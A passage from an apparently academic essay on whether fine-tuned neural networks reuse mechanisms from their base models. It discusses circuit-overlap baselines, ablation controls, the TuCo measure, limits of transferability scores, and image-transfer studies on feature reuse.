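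Each component's effect on the answer was estimated with two methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). Both compare a normal prompt with an altered one that has a different answer, then multiply the change in a component's output by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that change. They differ in how they estimate this sensitivity.

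With EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Two random sets, each containing 10% of a model's components, would have an overlap of about 0.05. The 0.56 is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than this comparison suggests, because the average includes pairs of tasks as different as addition and science questions.

EAP-IG and RelP agreed much less about a single task. The circuits they found for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23 on average. If we compared an EAP-IG circuit from a base model with a RelP circuit from its fine-tuned version, we might conclude that fine-tuning had replaced the mechanism, even if the circuits differed only because we had changed the method.

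Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. For a typical addition problem, EAP-IG's top 10% consisted of 24 components, nearly all MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks from the same 26 must share at least 22, so their overlap is at least 22/26, or about 0.85, whatever the two tasks are.

Llama-3.2-3B has more heads in its circuits, but 14 of the 17 components shared by all six task circuits are still MLP blocks. Of the three shared heads, one mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens are relevant to the task. Li and Subramani see this as preliminary evidence that the shared components do general-purpose work.

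In earlier work, Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as evidence that the model used the same algorithm for both. Li and Subramani point out that a component may appear in two circuits only because every task needs it. That objection is weaker for heads than for MLP blocks, and IOI and the coloured-objects task are plausibly related. Still, to judge how strongly the 78% overlap supports a shared algorithm, we would need to know how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap.

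The same is true of fine-tuning. Suppose the circuits for a task before and after fine-tuning overlap by 0.6. If circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model overlap by 0.56, then 0.6 is almost no evidence that fine-tuning preserved anything specific to the task. If unrelated tasks overlap by only 0.1, and repeated extractions of the circuit from the base model overlap by 0.65, then 0.6 suggests that nearly all of the circuit survived.

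Each study has to measure its own baselines with the same settings it uses for its main comparison, because the 0.56 figure depends on the method, the model and the size of the circuits. With RelP, for instance, unrelated circuits shared far fewer components. Li and Subramani also did not compare circuits before and after fine-tuning.

### Testing whether a model depends on a circuit

Ablation is a more direct test, but it also needs a baseline, because removing almost any part of a model does some damage. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with two controls. The first was a random set of components from outside the circuit, of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. The second was the circuit of another task. They then repeated everything with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the units inside an MLP block:

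| Circuit units and method | Share of a typical example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra loss compared with ablating random components (% of normal accuracy) | Extra loss compared with ablating other tasks' circuits (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 |
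| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 |

The first row shows how much the choice of control matters. Ablating an EAP-IG circuit did far more damage than ablating random components, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much. The comparison with random components therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the EAP-IG circuit for the task.

Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not also in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So a mostly generic circuit can contain task-specific components.

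Neuron circuits are much more specific, but a task's circuit contains only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical example. Even if fine-tuning preserved every neuron in the circuit, we would know little about the rest.

IOI is especially problematic at this level because ablating its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy on IOI at all. Li and Subramani found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B with circuits made of learned features instead of neurons. They concluded that the features shared by IOI sentences represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ from sentence to sentence.

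Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with gaps in the last column of 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7 points. But the choice of replacement value can affect smaller differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections specific to one condition helped slightly more in that condition than in others. This advantage was statistically significant when they replaced ablated outputs with those from altered prompts, but it nearly vanished when they used zeros.

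It also matters whether a study tests components or connections. If we keep a head and all its outgoing connections, information can pass through connections that were never part of the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the small core of connections that appeared in every condition's circuit. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher when they kept every connection leaving the core's components than when they kept only the core's connections. So if a fine-tuned model works well with only the base circuit's heads, those heads are enough, but they may communicate differently than before.

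The share of the total logit difference lost when the old heads are ablated is a better measure than the absolute loss of whether fine-tuning made the model depend more or less on them. When Chhabra and colleagues ablated groups of heads from the original IOI circuit, the logit difference changed much more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. That suggests fine-tuning strengthened those heads, but the total logit difference had also more than tripled after three passes, so the same percentage loss would be more than three times as large in absolute terms.

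A small loss from ablation is also ambiguous, because backup heads can take over when the main ones are missing, as they do in GPT-2 small. Ablating the backups at the same time helps if we know which heads they are. We can also run the base model's circuit alone in the fine-tuned model to test whether the old components can do the task without new ones.

Neither test shows that the components still do the same job. To check this, we can look at what each head attends to and which names it makes more likely, as Chhabra and colleagues did. We can also swap outputs between the models. But if both models process the same sentence, a successful swap is weak evidence, because the two outputs may already be similar.

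A stricter test would be to run the base model on a sentence whose answer is "Anna" and insert the outputs of its name mover heads into the fine-tuned model while it processes a sentence whose answer is "Mary". If the fine-tuned model then answers "Anna", its later layers can still use the base model's head outputs. To check that the fine-tuned heads produce the same kind of signal, we would also insert their outputs into the base model.

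### Measures that don't start from a circuit

Finding circuits takes a lot of work, so some researchers compare models without identifying one. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's response to a particular prompt. At each layer, they take the fine-tuned model's residual stream x and pass it through both the base model's version of the layer and the fine-tuned version:

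base part = f_base(x)

fine-tuning part = f_tuned(x) - f_base(x)

They add up each part over all layers at the last token, which gives two lists of numbers, B and F. TuCo, short for tuning contribution, is the relative size of F:

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖B‖ + ‖F‖)

It is 0 if fine-tuning had no effect on any layer's output, and it gets closer to 1 as the fine-tuning part becomes larger than the base part.

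Nuti and colleagues show that this difference affects models' behavior. For example, when they made the fine-tuning part 25% larger in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models at each layer also reveals changes that comparing only their final states would miss. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts with several examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the two models' final states at first became more similar, but TuCo rose.

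However, TuCo can't tell us whether a model reuses an old mechanism. Suppose one head in a layer adds 2 units in the direction of "Mary", and that fine-tuning raises the layer's total to 4. This could happen in three ways:

- The old head doubles its output to 4.
- The old head still adds 2, and a new head adds another 2.
- The old head stops contributing, and a new head adds 4.

In all three cases the base part is 2 and the fine-tuning part is 4 - 2 = 2, so TuCo is 0.5, even though the first model has strengthened its old mechanism and the third has replaced it. TuCo also sums across layers before measuring size, so opposite changes in different layers can cancel out.

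Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to test whether two models use the same algorithm without saying what the algorithm is. They create variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether a model's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because the other model then looks like another variant.

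Sun and Toneva first tried this method on 600 small transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. All of the models were at least 96% accurate, but each used one of six algorithms that Sun and Toneva had written by hand. Four sort the list, and two count duplicates. The method distinguished algorithms that accuracy could not. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms scored lower, and the average score between a sorting model and a counting model was only 0.01.

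It also gave plausible results for IOI, where earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

For language models, though, the method still relies on a known circuit, because Sun and Toneva made the variants by altering components outside the IOI circuit. They also compared separately trained models. But a fine-tuned model starts with its base model's weights, so many of its internal states may stay similar even if the mechanism for one task changes. Before using a high score as evidence of reuse, we would want to see the score fall when fine-tuning is known to have replaced a mechanism.

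### A working definition

Someone who wants to apply what they know about a base model to its fine-tuned version mainly needs to know whether the fine-tuned model depends on the known circuit and whether that circuit still does the same thing. Shared components and small weight changes can be evidence of this kind of reuse, but neither is necessary or sufficient for it.

From here on, a fine-tuned model reuses a pretrained mechanism to the extent that its performance on the target task causally depends on the base model's circuit and the circuit still performs the same function. Ablating the circuit must reduce that performance clearly more than ablating a comparable circuit for an unrelated task. Fine-tuning may strengthen the circuit, add components to it or divide the work differently among its heads, as long as the circuit as a whole keeps its function. L10H10's new role is therefore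 compatible with reuse. The model that learned to answer "John" does not reuse the old mechanism, even though it kept many of the heads.

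## Why accuracy does not settle whether a mechanism was reused

The definition of reuse makes it possible to state the argument step by step:

1. Researchers choose transferability scores for their agreement with fine-tuned accuracy.
2. Models can reach the same accuracy with different mechanisms.
3. Which mechanism a model ends up with depends partly on the recipe, and a score computed from the base model and the target data contains no information about the recipe.
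4. So a score's agreement with accuracy does not establish that it agrees with reuse.

This conclusion is modest because some scores may still predict reuse well. Its importance depends on how strongly accuracy and reuse are correlated in practice.

### How researchers choose scores

You et al., like most researchers in this area, validate scores only against performance after fine-tuning. Critics of the scores have mostly used the same standard. *Newer is not always better* proposes relative accuracy, which is still a measure of accuracy.

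Nguyen and colleagues come closest to an exception, because they also tested whether LEEP predicts how quickly fine-tuning converges. Convergence speed is a little closer to reuse than accuracy is, since a model that already has the right mechanism might learn the task faster. But a model could also learn quickly because its weights are easy to change, and a training curve doesn't show which components improved.

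If we choose scores by how well they predict accuracy, we also favour scores that track predictors of accuracy other than reuse. The fixed ranking of Singh and colleagues did very well by mostly putting larger models first, but we have no reason to assume that larger models reuse more of their mechanisms.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted how many components carry out a task in networks with the same accuracy. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. All 30 networks reached 100% accuracy.

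To find the units that carried the answer, He and colleagues gave a network two beginnings, such as 100 (an odd number of 1s) and 110 (an even number). They replaced some units' values after the first beginning with their values after the second, then gave the network the same ending. If its output matched the second beginning, those units carried the odd-or-even information. The circuit size is the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, 19 had a size of three and one had a size of four.

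They ran a similar test on IOI with GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which a Stanford group had trained with one recipe and different random seeds. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in which name was repeated. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last word with the outputs from the other prompt, and checked whether the model switched to the other name. These are the success rates for the best set of each size:

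| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 |

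These circuits are much smaller than the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found, because the test identifies only heads that are enough to switch the answer at the last word, not every head that contributes.

GPT-2 small's best pair of heads works less than half the time, while the other models' best pairs work more than 90% of the time. The five seed models all need the same number of heads unless we raise the cutoff to 95%, when seeds 49 and 343 need a third. The number can also change during training. In one seed model, it went from two to three and back to two at the 95% cutoff over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

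The paper is a preprint, so its results deserve some caution. But this part is fairly easy to check, because He and colleagues tested every head and every pair of heads in all six models and provide full tables of results for the sets they considered.

A bigger limitation is that we can infer little about the algorithm from circuit size. Two networks could run the same algorithm, one with two units and the other with three, and under the working definition, dividing the computation differently among units is compatible with reuse. The counts show that accuracy doesn't determine which components a network uses. Sun and Toneva's small transformers are better evidence that it doesn't determine the algorithm either, but because their algorithms were hand-written, we can't use them to estimate how often training produces such differences.

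He and colleagues also constructed two networks that have the same output probabilities two steps after any given input. In one, four noisy units feed back into each other, while in the other the signal passes along a chain with no feedback. No number of trials can tell them apart if we only set the input and observe the output at that delay. If we also record one unit at the step in between, about 17 trials are enough for odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network. Observing the output at a different delay can also reveal the difference.

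The recurrent networks and the six GPT-2-size models all started from random weights, which could have led them towards different circuits from the beginning. Fine-tuning runs that share a base model start from the same weights, which may lead them to the same circuit. These experiments therefore show that many mechanisms can produce high accuracy, but not how often a model stops using its pretrained mechanism during fine-tuning.

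### One base model, different recipes

A tiny model with invented numbers can show how a recipe changes a model's internals without changing its accuracy. Each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. The base model has already learned the feature h = x₁ + x₂, which equals the right answer. A new last layer multiplies h by a number v, which starts at 0. In the target training data, x₂ is always 0. A typical example is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, with the answer 1.

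If we train only the last layer, v rises to 1. The model then computes x₁ + x₂ and is right on every input, including those where x₂ is not 0.

With full fine-tuning, the feature can change too. It is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where b₁ and b₂ both start at 1. Changing b₂ doesn't affect the model's answers on the training examples, because x₂ is always 0 there, so b₂ stays at 1. Raising either v or b₁ brings the model's answer closer to the right one, so both rise. When the training steps are very small, b₁² - v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1, at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27.

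Both models now make no errors on inputs like those in the training data. But given x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model with the unchanged feature outputs 1, while the fully fine-tuned model outputs 0.79, because it now gives x₁ more weight than x₂. The base model weighted them equally.

We could also train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. When full fine-tuning starts, v is already 1 and no error remains, so the feature doesn't change. A transferability score would be the same for all three recipes.

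This simplifies an argument by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They studied networks with two linear layers and proved that, under mild conditions, full fine-tuning with a random new last layer leads to errors outside the training data even if the pretrained features are perfect. These errors occur at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't prevent them.

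They then tested the idea on real image classifiers. One dataset, Living-17, has 17 categories of animal. The training images show some kinds of each animal, such as black bears and sloth bears, and a second test set shows others, such as brown bears and polar bears. Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's last-layer features moved during fine-tuning:

| Recipe | Average movement of features | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds |
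|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0 | 96.5% | 82.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 0.0011 | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| All layers from the start | 0.0188 | 97.1% | 77.8% |

The table reports how far the features moved on familiar kinds. There, full fine-tuning moved them about 17 times as far as the two-stage recipe did, yet accuracy differed by only 0.7 percentage points. This comparison is better evidence about recipes than the earlier comparisons of training methods, because the accuracies are nearly equal.

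However, features can move without the model replacing the mechanism that produces them. They move when that mechanism gets stronger. They also move when they are rotated, which means that the model expresses the same information in a different mixture of numbers, and the last layer can fully compensate for this. Kumar and colleagues used a distance that ignores rotations in their theory, but the table measures movement with an ordinary distance that includes them. The researchers didn't ablate any components, so the table shows that the recipe affects the model's internals, but not whether any of the three models stopped using an old mechanism.

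The accuracies on unfamiliar animals suggest the objection that, if features that move a lot lead to worse results on unfamiliar data, perhaps we could detect reuse by testing accuracy more broadly, without looking inside the model. The average accuracy over all ten unfamiliar test sets seems to support this. It was 66.2% when only the last layer was trained, 68.9% with the two-stage recipe and 59.3% with full fine-tuning.

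But the pattern depends on the quality of the pretrained features and on how unfamiliar the test data is. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker base model on Living-17, full fine-tuning reached 71% on unfamiliar kinds, while training only the last layer reached 66%. Full fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that closely resembles the training data, by 92.3% to 82.7%. A model with high accuracy on unfamiliar data may therefore have kept good pretrained features or improved bad ones.

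These experiments, from 2022, cover only image classifiers, so they are not direct evidence about language models. Khoba and colleagues later cited the trade-off as a reason to test transferability scores with several fine-tuning methods, but they still judged the scores by accuracy on the target dataset.

The effect of the recipe also limits how well any score of this kind could predict reuse. Suppose we fine-tune many base models with several recipes each, and a third of the variance in reuse comes from differences between recipes for the same base model and data. The correlation between such a score and reuse could then be at most √(2/3), or about 0.82. Using one recipe throughout would raise this limit, but differences between random seeds would remain.

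### What the scores cannot distinguish

Base models that work differently can also get the same score. If two models give their pretraining labels the same probabilities for every target image, they have the same LEEP score, even if their hidden layers compute different things.

The H-score and LogME depend on the last-layer features, so they are the same for any two models with the same features on the target data. In the earlier example with tigers and buses, one model might produce its feature values by detecting stripes, and another might produce the same values by detecting green backgrounds. Neither score would distinguish the two models, but ablating the stripe detector would damage only the first.

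Even some differences in the features themselves have no effect. If we multiply a model's features by any invertible matrix A, the H-score becomes

tr( (A C Aᵀ)⁻¹ · A M Aᵀ ) = tr( C⁻¹ M )

where C is the covariance of the features and M is the covariance of their class averages. The matrix A cancels out, so we could make one feature a thousand times smaller without changing the H-score. This would matter in fine-tuning, because a new last layer learns very slowly from a tiny feature and might come to rely on others instead. LogME does respond to the relative sizes of features, but not to a rotation or to rescaling all of them equally.

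Few-shot accuracy has a similar limitation. It is the same for any two models that give the same answers to the same prompts, however they produce those answers.

### Scores that use a model's features

One might object that the H-score and LogME do use the model's internals. They measure how well the pretrained features already separate the target classes, and if the features do this well, there is less need to change them during fine-tuning.

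When only the last layer is trained, the model is certain to use pretrained features, so inferring reuse from a high H-score is most convincing in this setting. But a model with an H-score of 0.1 keeps those features just as completely as one with a score of 0.8. The score may indicate how useful the features will be, but we know the model keeps them because its earlier layers aren't trained.

With full fine-tuning, the objection implies that models with high scores will change less. The model that adds x₁ and x₂ is a counterexample. Its feature was perfect, but full fine-tuning still changed it because the last layer started at 0, which made the model's first answers wrong.

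The derivation of the H-score in *PACTran* helps explain the gap. It starts from a matrix B that describes how strongly inputs and labels depend on each other. If we keep the features fixed and fit the best last layer by least squares, the remaining error is

‖B‖² - H

The H-score is therefore the part of this dependence that a last layer can capture with the old features. It indicates how much a model could achieve without changing those features, but not whether training will change them. Models with high scores may still change less on average, which we could test by comparing their scores with the results of ablation after fine-tuning.

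### What a correlation with accuracy implies

Suppose that, across a set of fine-tuned models, a score has correlation *a* with accuracy, and accuracy has correlation *b* with reuse. Then *a* and *b* limit the possible values of *c*, the correlation between the score and reuse.

To find the limits, we can put the three correlations in a 3 by 3 matrix with 1s on the diagonal. As *An Explicit Formula for Vertex Enumeration in the CUT(n) Polytope* (2025) explains, a correlation matrix must be positive semi-definite, which means that no weighted sum of the three quantities can have a negative variance. Its determinant therefore can't be negative:

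1 + 2abc - a² - b² - c² ≥ 0

We can rearrange this as (c - ab)² ≤ (1 - a²)(1 - b²), so c must lie in the range

ab ± √( (1 - a²)(1 - b²) )

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, then ab = 0.4 and the square root is 0.52, so c, the correlation between the score and reuse, could be anywhere from -0.12 to 0.92. When a and b are both positive, c is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. With a = 0.8, this requires b to be above 0.6.

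The same limits apply to Spearman's rank correlation, which *Compatible Matrices of Spearman's Rank Correlation* (2018) defines as the ordinary correlation between ranks. Most of the studies of transferability scores use Kendall's tau instead, and its limits are narrower. If tau is 0.8 between score and accuracy, the two put 90% of pairs of models in the same order. If tau is 0.5 between accuracy and reuse, they agree on 75% of pairs. In the worst case, the 10% and the 25% of disagreements involve different pairs, so score and reuse disagree on 35% of pairs, which is a tau of 0.3. In the best case, the 10% falls within the 25%. Score and reuse then agree on that 10%, because both disagree with accuracy there, and they disagree only on the remaining 15%, which is a tau of 0.7.

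In general, when a and b are positive and there are no ties, tau between score and reuse must lie between a + b - 1 and 1 - |a - b|. This fits a result in *Compatibility and attainability of matrices of correlation-based measures of concordance* (2018), which proves that every matrix of Kendall's taus is also a correlation matrix of variables that behave like fair coin flips. These are the limits on c when a = 0.8:

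| b | Ordinary or Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.60 to 0.60 | -0.20 to 0.20 |
| 0.5 | -0.12 to 0.92 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 to 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 to 0.98 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

So a tau of 0.8 would be fairly strong evidence if b were known to be high. But published taus are usually lower. In the tests by Khoba and colleagues, LogME's tau averaged 0.54 with full fine-tuning. With an ordinary tau of 0.54, b would have to be above 0.46 to guarantee a positive relationship with reuse. But this is a weighted tau, whose weights change with the rankings being compared, so 0.46 is only a rough guide.

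Here is an invented example with five models, where rank 1 means the highest score, accuracy or degree of reuse:

| Model | Rank by accuracy | Rank by score | Rank by reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Kendall's tau is 0.4 between score and accuracy and 0.6 between accuracy and reuse, but 0 between score and reuse. The corresponding Spearman correlations are 0.6, 0.7 and -0.1. Someone who used the score to find a model that keeps its mechanism would choose B, which ranks fourth out of five for reuse.

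The limits give only the range of possible correlations. If the score's errors in predicting accuracy are unrelated to reuse, the ordinary correlation between score and reuse is ab, which is 0.4 when a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The score would then contain some information about reuse, but much less than its correlation with accuracy suggests.

### How closely accuracy and reuse go together

The argument is much weaker if b is close to 1, and there are reasons to think b could be high. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and changes them in small steps. If a mechanism already helps with the task, strengthening it may well be easier than building another. Chhabra et al. and Prakash et al. both found that, in accurate fine-tuned models, fine-tuning had strengthened mechanisms from the base model.

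To establish a high correlation between accuracy and reuse, however, we would need to find both reuse in accurate models and less reuse in less accurate ones. If all the models in a set reuse their mechanisms to about the same degree, there is almost no variation for accuracy to predict. We could then guess "reuse" every time and nearly always be right, but this would not be evidence for a transferability score.

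The correlation between accuracy and reuse may also be much weaker among the models that people choose between. The two might rise together across a set that includes very poor models. But if every model has 98% or 99% accuracy, we may learn little about their mechanisms from the small differences in accuracy.

In some settings, b could be negative. Kumar and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training only the last layer, which keeps every pretrained feature, and 97.3% by fine-tuning the whole model. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 49.1% to 56.5%. These results compare recipes, not base models, but they show that changing pretrained features can improve accuracy when the features don't suit the task well. Keeping features close to their original values doesn't always reduce accuracy. The two-stage recipe reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10, though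 only 51.8% on FMoW.

We can't derive b from the formulas for the scores. Someone has to fine-tune a varied set of models, measure both accuracy and reuse in each, and see how closely the two measurements match. Pretraining can also improve accuracy without the model reusing any features, which is another reason not to assume that b is high.

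## Benefits of pretraining that need no reused features

Pretraining changes the size of a network's weights, and this alone can make the network easier to train. A pretrained network can therefore become more accurate on a task than an identical network that started from random weights, even if it doesn't reuse any features it learned during pretraining.

Suppose a network's last layer multiplies a feature h by a number v. When the output is wrong, each training step changes the weights that produce h by an amount proportional to v. If v is 0.01, those weights barely move. If pretraining has raised v to 0.24, they move 24 times as far for the same error. The network may then learn the new task much faster, even if the pretrained h was useless for that task.

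Faster training and higher final accuracy are different benefits. If a randomly initialised network reaches the same accuracy when we train it for longer, pretraining has saved computing time but hasn't improved final accuracy.

### Keeping the scale and destroying the features

To find out how much of the benefit comes from learned features, researchers compare three starting points for fine-tuning:

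- **Weight transfer:** copy the pretrained weights.
- **Statistics transfer:** give each layer new random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's pretrained weights.
- **Random initialisation:** use ordinary random weights, with no information from the pretrained network.

For example, a 3 by 3 filter that detects vertical edges might have -1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Its weights have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/3. Nine random numbers with that mean and variance will be about the right size but will almost never form an edge detector.

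If weight transfer beats random initialisation, the share of the gain that the statistics explain is

(statistics transfer - random) / (weight transfer - random)

A share close to 1 means the gain is not evidence of reuse. The pretrained network may still use its old edge detectors, but it could have reached that accuracy without them.

Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) used this control in *Transfusion*, where they fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen diseased eye than to a healthy one. With the full dataset of about 250,000 training images, pretraining raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, only from 96.4% to 96.7%.

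Pretraining had a much larger effect on training speed, and training was also considerably faster with statistics transfer than with random initialisation. The same was true for four of five diseases in a chest X-ray dataset. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the features, gave a similar speedup.

With fewer retina images, statistics transfer also improved final performance. These are the AUCs for ResNet-50:

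| Training images | Random initialisation | Statistics transfer | Weight transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, the statistics explain 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained, or 73%. The differences in the other two rows are too small to divide reliably.

Raghu and colleagues also found signs of feature reuse in the lowest layers. As they copied more of the pretrained network, the first layer added the largest speedup. However, filters generated from a formula for detecting stripes and edges worked equally well in that layer, so the edge detectors that helped the network didn't have to come from pretraining.

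### When the features do matter

These experiments used large datasets that look very different from ImageNet, and only convolutional networks, which build in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison on five medical datasets, and added vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about images. Here are the results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (DeiT-S) on two of the datasets:

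| Network | Dataset | Random initialisation | Statistics transfer | Weight transfer | Share explained by statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Lymph node tissue | 94.8% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 | Skin lesions | 66.4% | 63.5% | 79.5% | None |
| DeiT-S | Lymph node tissue | 92.1% | 91.6% | 96.2% | None |
| DeiT-S | Skin lesions | 57.6% | 60.7% | 82.4% | 13% |

The tissue results are AUCs, and the skin results are recall, the share of a condition's cases that the network finds.

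For ResNet-50 on tissue images, the statistics account for 92% of the gain, but the gain is only 1.2 points. The standard deviation across five runs was as high as 0.8 points, so the 92% is very uncertain. On skin lesions, weight transfer gained 13.1 points, while statistics transfer did worse than ordinary random weights. Weight transfer's gain there must have come from something more specific than the size of the weights, most likely learned features.

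Of the five datasets, the skin dataset is the most similar to ImageNet and has about 25,000 images, while the tissue dataset is the least similar and has over 300,000. Matsoukas and colleagues found that pretraining generally helped more when the target dataset was small or resembled ImageNet. Evidence of feature reuse was also strongest when pretraining helped most. They argue that the earlier studies had found an unusual case in which features matter little.

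The network's design matters too. DeiT-S gained 4.1 points on the same tissue images, and none of the gain came from the statistics. We therefore can't tell from the dataset alone whether a gain depends on features.

Matsoukas and colleagues also looked for reuse inside the fine-tuned networks. They reset one layer at a time to its weights from before fine-tuning and measured how much performance fell. In networks that had started with pretrained weights, resetting most layers lowered performance only slightly. This is better evidence of reuse than a gain in accuracy, but resetting a layer that the network no longer needs would also have little effect. To rule that out, we would have to ablate the layer as well.

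### Shuffled images

We can destroy the visual structure that pretrained features detect instead of destroying the features in the weights. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the target images into square blocks and shuffled them. They then trained ResNet-50 on the shuffled images, starting from either ImageNet weights or random ones. Many shapes survive the shuffling when the blocks are large, but only the mix of colours is left when each block is a single pixel.

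On ordinary clipart images, the pretrained network reached 74.3% accuracy and the randomly initialised one 57.9%. As the blocks became smaller, the relative advantage of pretraining shrank for clipart and photographs, which is what we would expect if it came from visual features. The advantage didn't show this decline for simple pen drawings, which look much less like ImageNet photographs.

However, the speed at which the pretrained network learned the training images stayed fairly steady even when the blocks were very small, while the randomly initialised network slowed down sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the speed benefit does not depend on feature reuse and attributed it to "low-level statistics" of the images, such as the distribution of pixel values. But the pretrained networks also kept the scale of their original weights, which could explain some of the speedup.

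Neyshabur and colleagues also fine-tuned networks from different stages of pretraining. The gain in training speed began to level off after about 10 passes through ImageNet, but final accuracy on photographs and clipart kept improving until about 60. Training speed alone therefore doesn't reflect most of the later improvement, so convergence speed, which Nguyen and colleagues used as an extra test of LEEP, is a doubtful substitute for a measure of reuse.

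The same study contains evidence for reuse. When the researchers fine-tuned two networks from the same pretrained weights on chest X-rays, the features in their first block of layers had a similarity of 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two networks trained from random weights, it was 0.01. The fine-tuned networks were also similar to the original pretrained network in the first layer (0.62), but hardly at all in the last block (0.05). Any reuse was therefore probably concentrated in the early layers.

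### Similar features and larger gains

If pretraining helps because its features are reused, we might expect it to help most where fine-tuning changes those features least. In *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*, Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023) tested this on seven medical datasets of 480 to about 10,000 images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 from weights pretrained on either ImageNet or RadImageNet, a large collection of medical scans.

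They compared each layer before and after fine-tuning with canonical correlation analysis, or CCA. Suppose X contains a layer's features before fine-tuning and Y contains them afterwards, for the same images. CCA finds a weighted sum of the features in X and a weighted sum of the features in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and continues until it has p pairs. The similarity is the average correlation:

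ρ = (1/p) Σᵢ corr(Xaᵢ, Ybᵢ)

The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ contain the weights for pair i. If fine-tuning only rotates or rescales the features, the similarity stays at 1. This is an advantage over the ordinary distance that Kumar and colleagues used.

Juodelyte and colleagues found that datasets with higher similarity did not have larger gains over random initialisation, whichever layer they looked at. ImageNet pretraining raised AUC from 85.2% to 94.3% on breast ultrasound images, for instance, but only from 64.3% to 64.9% on thyroid images.

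This is fairly weak evidence against a link between reuse and gains. With only seven datasets, a correlation would have to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The datasets also left different amounts of room for improvement. On chest X-rays, the randomly initialised network had an AUC of 97.9%, so pretraining could add at most 2.1 points, however many features the pretrained network reused.

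All the networks also used the same small initial learning rate. Neyshabur and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks generally did better with larger learning rates, so some of the measured gains may reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

CCA has limits of its own:

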